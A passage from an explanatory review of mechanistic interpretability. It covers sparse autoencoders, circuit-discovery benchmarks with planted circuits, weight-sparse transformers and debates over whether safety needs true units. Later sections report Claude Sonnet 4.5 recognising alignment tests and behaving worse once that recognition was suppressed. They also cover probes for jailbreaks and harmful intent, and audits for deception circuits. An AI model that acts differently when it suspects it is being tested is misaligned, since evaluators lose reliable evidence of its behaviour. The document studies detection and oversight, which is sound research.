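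When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the approximations worked well in small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, preserving on average at least 97 per cent of correct answers for every combination of task and architecture. Giving every letter the same role worked badly in these networks, but well in networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. The method's success therefore depends on the structure that a task requires, not just on having many adjustable numbers.

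The researchers also found this structure in seven language models and tested one, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Interventions provide the most direct evidence that the structure affects behaviour. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

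A flat list could represent the same sentences if it had a separate latent for every pair, such as "cats as subject", but the list would grow quickly. The test with lists of nouns used 300 nouns and 12 positions, which would require 3,600 latents for the pairs, compared with 312 vectors for the nouns and positions. Separate latents would also give no way to predict a new pair. The tensor-product approximations still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject after training without any such sentences, which suggests that the networks combine words and roles systematically.

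The method doesn't determine the roles uniquely. Positions counted from both ends can reproduce positions counted from the left, so a good match may include distinctions the network doesn't make. The researchers also chose the roles themselves, and they don't claim that the network literally computes tensor products.

### Parts that matter a little

Sometimes the parts are discrete but their involvement is a matter of degree. Suppose three parts each add 1 to the score for the right answer, while 200 others each add 0.02. A cut-off of 0.1 lists only the first three, but the parts it leaves out supply 4 of the total 7. The heads and MLP blocks that appear in the circuit for every task make such cut-offs harder to interpret, because a general-purpose part may have a moderate effect on almost anything.

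The way Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text shows how partial contributions can add up to something that no part represents alone. Five attention heads in the first layer compute most of the initial count. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only their sum forms the curve that represents the count. Later, several heads estimate how many characters still fit on the line of text. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others distinguish the two cases.

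Not every small response is a contribution. Packing 150 counts into six dimensions makes some distant counts overlap slightly, so a probe for one count also responds weakly to others. Gurnee and colleagues call this interference and say the attention calculation suppresses it. Attention exponentiates scores to get weights, so a score of 8 receives about 400 times the weight of an interfering score of 2. A cut-off is easier to justify when the network's own computation suppresses the responses below it.

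The thresholds built into SAEs don't have this justification. Suppose a feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the inputs that contain it, and its JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.3. The latent will miss the feature on 30 per cent of those inputs, but they account for only 2.7 per cent of the feature's total squared strength, so the loss would barely lower explained variance. A TopK SAE's threshold varies by input. With k = 2, it drops a feature of strength 0.5 if two others are stronger, but keeps one of strength 0.3 if only one other is stronger.

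Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error left when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in its size. Random noise would be hard to predict from the activation. Large and small SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens.

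Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error, which probably includes features the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the rest of the error hardly changed with dictionary size at a given level of sparsity. This remainder still affected the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. But a new SAE trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable latents. A better search for the active latents reduced the remainder only slightly. These results suggest that some of what the model uses is not a sparse sum of directions, but they don't show what it is instead.

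Feucht and colleagues' study of addition shows how a cut-off can leave out neurons whose output lies mostly outside the subspace being studied. They scored each neuron in one MLP block by how much of its output lay in the subspace that holds the sum. A cut-off of 0.4 selected 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the block. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the block's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent.

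The list therefore explains most of what the block does for addition, but the remaining errors came mostly from problems with two large numbers. The selected neurons respond periodically, for example to every fifth or tenth number, and the researchers suspect that the cut-off excluded some neurons with longer periods.

### Telling the cases apart

Discrete units can still be good approximations. Ten latents were enough to closely reconstruct Claude's curve for 150 character counts, and Gurnee and colleagues found the curve only because they had the latents first. Their earlier attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to probe for. A list is most misleading when we treat its length as the number of variables or assume that whatever it omits is noise. The table lists some warning signs.

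| What to check | Sign of separate units | Sign of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Where natural activations lie | In clusters, with gaps between them | Throughout the space between latents, which suggests a continuous variable |
| What happens when an activation moves gradually between two latents | The output changes in steps | The output passes through sensible intermediate values, which suggests a continuous variable |
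| What a larger dictionary adds | Latents for new things | Latents that divide the range of old ones, which suggests a continuous variable |
| Whether a rule learned from some word–role pairs predicts others | It fails on new pairs | It works on new pairs, which suggests bound structure |
| How the list changes with the cut-off | It stays the same over a wide range | It keeps growing, and the omitted parts matter together, which suggests graded involvement |

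Each sign can mislead if researchers use it alone. In ordinary web text, the activations for each weekday were so scattered that the gaps between days seemed filled. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removed the shift that the passage gave to all seven, and seven clear clusters appeared.

The staircase pattern also depends on where researchers intervene, since moving the activation near the output produced smooth changes. Some of the pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, which are discrete, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names. They caution that nobody fully understands why activations have regions where small changes make little difference. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and the same tests have yet to be tried on a continuous one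 such as colour.

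## Do the criteria find units that were built in?

Researchers can check a criterion directly on a network whose units they built in, but not on a trained language model, because nobody knows what its right units are. If a criterion misses a built-in unit, its results on a language model deserve less trust. A success is weaker evidence than a failure, because built-in units may be more distinct than the ones that ordinary training produces.

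### Planted circuits

Shi and colleagues compiled their test programs with Tracr, which takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. The circuit for calculating the proportion of x's has 10 edges, and the circuit for reversing a list has 15.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ACDC on both circuits. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time and deleting any edge whose removal barely changes the output. With zero ablation, it recovered both perfectly. Miller and colleagues showed that this success depends on matching ablations.

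The usual score for recovery is the chance that a method ranks a random part of the true circuit above a random part outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The SAE-based method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) scored 1 on four Tracr programs. This was an easy test because a compiled transformer does only one task, so any active head probably belongs to the circuit.

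Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used training to build in known circuits. They assigned each variable of a known algorithm to a part of a new transformer, then trained the transformer to match the algorithm's results under the same interchange interventions.

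Checking that a swap at the assigned node has the predicted effect is not enough by itself. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and one node holds 3x. Two other nodes could each hold x, with one added to the output and the other subtracted. These cancel, so the output is still right, and swapping the first node has the predicted effect. But swapping only one of the other two changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the parts with no assigned variable, and penalised any effect on the output.

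InterpBench contains 86 of these transformers: 85 implement Tracr programs and one identifies indirect objects. On 16 of them, ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well. ACDC did much better than edge attribution patching (EAP) with a single gradient. A random ACDC score was higher than a random EAP score 91 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the networks to near perfection left them with very small gradients, which would put EAP at a disadvantage. If so, a method can fail such a test because of how the researchers planted the circuit.

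For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another transformer with a planted circuit for identifying indirect objects. The table gives recovery scores for the circuit's edges.

| Method | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge in turn | 0.28 |
| EAP, with three kinds of ablation | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, two versions | 0.71 and 0.81 |
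| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 |
| Single-gradient estimate for whole nodes | 0.30 |

Patching each edge measures the effect that EAP estimates, yet it did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow. They add that it may miss joint effects because it considers edges one at a time, but EAP has the same limitation. In GPT-2 Small, patching each edge found circuits that matched the model's behaviour on this task slightly better than those found by any other method. A good match to behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to the true edges. But this is only one planted circuit, and the random baseline's score of 0.44 suggests that small differences in the table mean little.

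The planted circuits don't always pass the usual tests. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks was between 63 and 100 per cent. A researcher relying on this sufficiency test would have rejected some of the true circuits. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to making so many replacements at once, which they say pushes the activations far outside their normal range.

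Planted circuits are probably easier to find than learned ones. In InterpBench's network for indirect objects, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, while swapping one outside it did so at most 0.1 per cent of the time. In GPT-2 Small, swapping a component of Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for other components, excluding the first MLP block. The comparison between the networks is inexact because the planted circuit gives each step a whole layer.

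Cross-layer transcoders have failed a test of this kind. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes logical functions in several steps, each using the previous step's result. The transcoder could replace these steps with a sum of one-step circuits. Its output still matched the network's behaviour, but it misrepresented how the network computed the answer.

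### Planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, many more than Korznikov and colleagues used. Some features were much more common than others. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, the arrangement that leads to absorption.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations. The average similarity between latents and their best-matching true features was mostly between 0.56 and 0.79. The SAEs therefore recovered the features only roughly, even though the activations were sparse sums of fixed directions.

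Chanin's main aim was to find out whether the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs can be trusted. The audit covered six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, and made three checks:

- Does the same SAE get the same score when the evaluation runs again with a different seed?
- Does the score improve as an SAE trains, and can it tell different SAEs apart?
- On artificial activations, do SAEs that recover the true features better get higher scores?

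Two of the scores did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Both scores are supposed to test whether latents are specific to a concept, so their failure means researchers have less evidence on that point than they had thought.

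TPP was very noisy when it removed few latents. With 50 removed, one SAE averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. With 500 removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The table shows how closely each score tracked the average similarity to the true features, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none.

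| Latents removed | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (standard setting) | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

Even at the standard setting, where SCR looks acceptable, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Probing did better, with a correlation with the true quality of between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But its scores often reached their ceiling too early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99 per cent for almost every SAE, regardless of how well it had recovered the features. The most reliable score was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, although it still didn't separate similar SAEs well.

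Chanin could not run the third check on interpretability scores or causal editing, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and causal editing requires a real language model. The artificial activations also contain no curves or bound pairs, so tests on them can show that an SAE fails when its assumptions hold, but not how it behaves when those assumptions are false.

### Networks trained to have clear units

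Researchers can also train a network in a way that favours distinct units, without planting particular ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

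They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (the circuit) that could do it when every other node was fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

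The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Even this circuit is connected to the rest of the network. Its main components have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did so in both the circuit and the complete model. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes. This suggests that the dense models may use the same mechanism, but a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

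Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model's weights sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

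The true circuits in a sparse model are also unknown, so researchers still need a criterion to find them. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the finding of smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was less consistent. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

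In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for the circuit 100 times, using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. These circuits had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages instead, which may give more faithful circuits.

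To connect sparse models with existing ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. They changed a node for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, converted the change with a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary. The edits show that the dense model has a direction that controls the type of mark, but not that a separate unit computes it.

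The evidence that training can give a network clear units is much stronger than the evidence that ordinary networks already have them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this, finding that many single nonzero weights in sparse models had a recognisable role, which was not true of dense models.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a separate function of one input. Ordinary training produced mixed wiring even though the task was fully modular. The wiring stayed mixed when they added noise of a constant size to the neurons. When the noise grew with a neuron's activation, the wiring divided into four groups, one for each function.

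For a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the average squared error by

σ² × Σ w²|h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, h is a hidden neuron's activation, and the sum runs over the weights w from hidden neurons to outputs. Constant noise corresponds to α = 0. Suppose the hidden layer has to pass on two quantities, a and b, and on some input a = 1 and b = 0. It can give each quantity its own neuron, or store (a + b)/√2 in one and (a − b)/√2 in the other. If α = 0, the sum is 2 either way, so training has no reason to prefer separate neurons. If α = 1, it is 1 for separate neurons and 1.41 for mixed ones. If α = 2, it is 1 either way, which fits the finding that this noise produced no modules in a network without a nonlinearity. In nonlinear networks, it did.

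A penalty on the product of squared weights and activations worked as well as noise did. But stronger noise made the networks less accurate, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. Golechha and colleagues rewarded clusterability and found that clear wiring doesn't guarantee specialised groups when the task is less separable.

### Which criteria have faced a test

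The table includes earlier results from networks or data with a known structure.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Clusters in the weights | Passed in Qian and colleagues' networks, where the number of groups matched the number of functions |
| Double dissociation | Failed in Plaut's network; passed Saha and colleagues' control with inseparable variables |
| Sparse dictionaries | Mixed: recovery on artificial data ranged from near-perfect to poor |
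| Circuits | Passed on Tracr if the ablations matched; mixed on InterpBench; pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task |
| Alignment with an algorithm | Failed with unrestricted maps; not tried with linear maps in the InterpBench study |
| Division of the weights | Stochastic parameter decomposition passed on five toy networks |

The missing test of linear maps would be especially useful. Mueller and colleagues found that, on ordinary language models, distributed alignment search matched hypothesised variables better than SAE latents did, and that the latents did no better than neurons. But nobody knows whether those models use the hypothesised variables. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting variables in subspaces instead of whole heads, which would let researchers check whether distributed alignment search finds the right directions.

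Most of these tests also lack some of the features that make language models hard to interpret. InterpBench's networks each have one circuit and too few features to show superposition. Chanin's artificial activations have thousands of overlapping features but no computation that uses them. The toy networks for parameter decomposition combine overlapping features with computation, but they have far fewer mechanisms than a language model.

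## Does alignment work need true units or useful ones?

No method has yet divided a large language model into one agreed set of units. How much this matters for AI safety depends on what the units are for. Some researchers think a network has a correct decomposition and the strongest safety claims depend on finding it. Others treat a decomposition as a tool and judge it by what it helps them predict or control. A third view is that different questions require different units.

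### Realism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist position. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over its learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation and hold that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at every layer, not just its output.

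Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Theories about electrons make so many accurate predictions that it would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new data, so their representations probably correspond to something real. They then apply the same reasoning to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm that the representations matter, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked in an entirely different way.

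This is a good argument that networks have real structure, but a weak one that only one decomposition is correct. Describing a layer with units a and b predicts exactly the same activations as describing it with a + b and a − b, so both descriptions are equally faithful by this definition. A complete record of the network's arithmetic is also perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as an explanation because it isn't concise, which makes the choice of units depend partly on how we measure conciseness.

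Researchers can aim to understand a network completely without believing that it has only one correct decomposition. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) without claiming uniqueness. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks that safety methods are more likely to keep working if we know why they work. Gao concedes that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

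A commenter on Gao's post doubts the goal is attainable, because no person could hold all of a large model's details in mind. A researcher who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

### Pragmatism

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed by its progress, citing the persistent errors of sparse dictionaries and the way self-repair obscures ablation results. They now choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that resembles one they expect in future models, and try the simplest methods first. They would also judge ambitious projects by how much they help with such tasks rather than by how accurately they reconstruct activations.

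Their main example is Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found a misaligned behaviour rate of 0 per cent. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They could do this without knowing whether the model recognised tests through one mechanism or several. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

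The DeepMind team also notes that in this kind of experiment it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing test recognition and not from a side effect of the intervention. This is the problem of specificity again. A pragmatist can leave open how many units the model has, but still needs evidence about what an intervention changes. Proxy tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

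### Pluralism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to pluralism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, although they don't use the word. They recommend treating the choice of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns of activity as a hypothesis. The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain, and several levels may each capture part of the same mechanism. For example, the attention heads that carry out a task can change during training while the algorithm stays much the same, so a claim about the algorithm can remain true after a claim about particular heads becomes false.

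This differs from pragmatism because, even after a researcher has chosen a question, a useful unit can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest checking neighbouring levels. If a neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers can check whether the rest of the population still performs the computation without it.

The best-known philosophical test for what counts as part of a mechanism is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver set out in the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Damage to the hippocampus impairs a rat's memory for places, and giving the rat a maze to learn changes activity in the hippocampus, so the hippocampus counts as a component of the mechanism for place memory. In a neural network, researchers can test whether a part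 affects the behaviour by ablating it, and whether the behaviour affects the part by comparing the part's activity when the model is and isn't doing the task.

The test is better at showing that a unit is relevant than at showing where its boundaries are. Suppose one neuron produces an answer and another does nothing. The pair passes as a group, because changing the pair changes the answer and doing the task changes the pair's activity. We could require each neuron to pass on its own, which would exclude the idle one. But this stricter rule would also exclude two neurons that each compensate when the other is changed.

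Another philosophical problem is that one physical device can seem to compute several functions. In an example Oron Shagrir described in 2001, a device has two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes AND if only a high voltage counts as 1, and OR if a medium voltage also counts as 1.

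Shagrir concluded that physical structure alone doesn't determine which computation a device performs, and that what its states represent helps determine this. Joe Dewhurst replied in 2018 that we can identify the states by the physical differences the device responds to, without deciding what they mean. On this view, the device performs one operation on three kinds of voltage, and AND and OR are two interpretations of it.

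Dewhurst's reply suggests that some disagreements about units are harmless. If one researcher calls the device an AND gate and another calls it an OR gate, they will still predict the same voltages as long as each remembers which voltages they counted as 0 and which as 1. Similarly, two researchers can interpret a neuron as "not both inputs" and "neither input" without harm if both keep track of its actual activations, but using either label without the activations is dangerous.

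### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested how useful dictionary features are for a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Some requests contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safeguards. They compared a linear probe, which can use every coordinate of the activation, with probes limited to one or a few SAE latents.

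The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts, from different datasets, included jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses a whole activation.

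They found the opposite. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

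Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with only a few latents. The model may have suitable features that the SAE missed or learned imperfectly, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal. The result therefore counts against using SAEs to build this detector, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a feature for harmful intent. The researchers became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

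The linear probe's success doesn't show that harmful intent is one unit either, because a linear probe can work equally well after any invertible linear mixing of the underlying variables.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of its best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then realised that only the harmless training prompts included questions, and corrected the data. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

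Other work from the same period mostly supports this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently help. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in data. Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they took each latent's highest activation across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that probes with an attention step, which can also combine information from the whole prompt, do about as well. They limit their conclusion to current SAEs, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* still describes pursuing more ambitious versions as reasonable.

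In hindsight, the DeepMind team considers SAEs most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to detect, a labelled dataset is usually a better starting point.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Editing seems to need true units more than detection does, because it appears natural to change a fact where the model stores it. ROME, an early editing method, works this way. Researchers add noise to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations of one MLP block at a time. They treat the block that does most to bring back "Paris" as the fact's location and make a small change to its weights. Barez and colleagues describe this procedure as causal tracing followed by a rank-one edit.

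In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption that causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, also shows where to edit it. They edited facts at many layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results. When the goal was to replace one fact with another, tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. They could successfully edit layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored. In a variant of the task that closely resembled tracing, the tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

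Tracing may correctly identify where a model stores a fact and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work. Suppose an MLP block in layer 6 adds 5 to the score for "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. If we edit layer 12 to add 8 to the score for "Rome" in the same prompts, the model answers "Rome", even though layer 12 never stored the original fact and layer 6 still does.

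Editing methods have since improved, partly by choosing the change within a layer more carefully. ROME and a successor, MEMIT, often damaged a model's other abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods, including AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced this damage by using findings about how models arrange knowledge in activation space.

How researchers choose which components to edit also matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compared edits to the components that look up a fact with edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components worked better when the researchers rephrased the question, and further training restored less of the old knowledge. This supports a limited form of realism, in which researchers can change an answer without finding the mechanism that produces it, but finding the mechanism can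 help them make a lasting change.

Dictionary units can also help remove knowledge from a network. PISCES, another method that Barez and colleagues describe, identifies SAE latents for an unwanted concept, finds the MLP weights that activate them, and reverses those latents' contribution to the weights. It reduced accuracy on the target concepts almost to chance, with fewer side effects than earlier methods. For this to work, the latents must cover the concept, but they don't have to be the network's only correct features. Knowledge that the dictionary assigns to an apparently unrelated latent may survive the edit.

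### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to decide how much a result supports. They use a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- If activations in a layer predict refusal, researchers may say only that they can read refusal from that layer.
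- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers may say that this intervention works under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new jailbreaks.
- If a jailbreak succeeded on a particular prompt, researchers may want to know what change would have made the model refuse that prompt. This requires stronger assumptions, because they can't observe both outcomes in the same run.

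DeepMind's probe belongs on the first step, which is enough for an alarm. Joshi and colleagues see this as compatible with pragmatism, but they object that success on a proxy task doesn't explain when that success will carry over. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even perfect accuracy on that data can't show which of the two a method has found.

They also argue that what researchers can identify depends on the experiments available to them. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two explanations of a network may be indistinguishable today but distinguishable with a new kind of intervention. Non-uniqueness therefore sometimes reflects the limits of current evidence rather than a permanent property of the network.

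Hu and colleagues add that knowing a part matters is different from knowing what it does. In their example, mice are preparing to move, and neurons in both halves of a motor area are active during the delay before the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Experimenters would have missed this if they had silenced only one half at a time, just as researchers who ablate one attention head at a time can miss a backup.

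Whether the mouse has one unit for the plan or two depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone studying how the brain stores the plan may count two, but someone who wants to erase the plan has to treat both halves as one target. The pluralist view therefore matters in practice, because units suited to describing how the plan is stored are the wrong ones for erasing it.

### Detecting a property and ruling one out

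The table shows what different safety uses require.

| Use | What researchers need to show | Is a unique decomposition necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | The detector works on new kinds of input | No |
| Finding unexpected behaviour | A unit suggests a hypothesis that other tests confirm | No |
| Steering | The intervention changes the behaviour without serious side effects | No |
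| Replacing a fact | The new answer appears in many contexts and other answers stay the same | No, though finding the mechanism can help |
| Removing knowledge permanently | No other part of the network can supply it | No, but the search must cover every copy |
| Showing that a capability is absent | Nothing in the network, alone or in combination, can produce it | No, but the inventory must be complete and the conclusion must hold under other divisions |

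The requirement in the last row is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a is 1 if a model internally represents a statement as true and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if its answer presents the statement as true and 0 otherwise. An auditor who divides the activations into a and b will find one unit for truth and another for the answer, but none for deception. If the auditor instead divides them into a + b and a − b, the second unit will be nonzero exactly when the answer contradicts what the model represents as true. Whether the claim "no unit represents deception" is true therefore depends on how the auditor divides the activations.

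The auditor can more safely ask whether anything later in the network depends on a − b, since the answer doesn't change with the list of units. But ruling out every such dependence requires checking combinations of units as well as single ones. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the plan to make AI safe by listing every feature is poorly specified. The example supports this objection, because even a complete list leaves open which combinations the auditor should check.

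Realists are therefore right that claims such as "no other part does this" require much more than a useful tool. They require a complete decomposition of the network, and a unique decomposition would not guarantee that researchers had found all of it. Any complete decomposition could support the claim, even if it were not unique, provided the conclusion held under every other way of dividing the network.

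Current methods are far from complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computation, when the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They also warn against checking only the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant, since a feature with a harmless description may also contribute to deception.

Combining many partial explanations may not solve the problem. Another commenter on Gao's post asks whether every small region of the data could have a valid explanation while the network as a whole had none. The strict test in adversarial parameter decomposition is meant to prevent this by requiring that explanations of different inputs can be combined, but the method's decompositions don't yet pass it against a strong adversary.

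Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects interpretability to provide robust guarantees. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he hoped more modestly to detect 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time, and to combine this with other safeguards. How much protection that gives depends on what the tool misses. Suppose it covers nine concepts in ten and detects each of those 90 per cent of the times the model uses it. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a covered concept three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, but a concept the tool doesn't cover will go undetected however often the model uses it.
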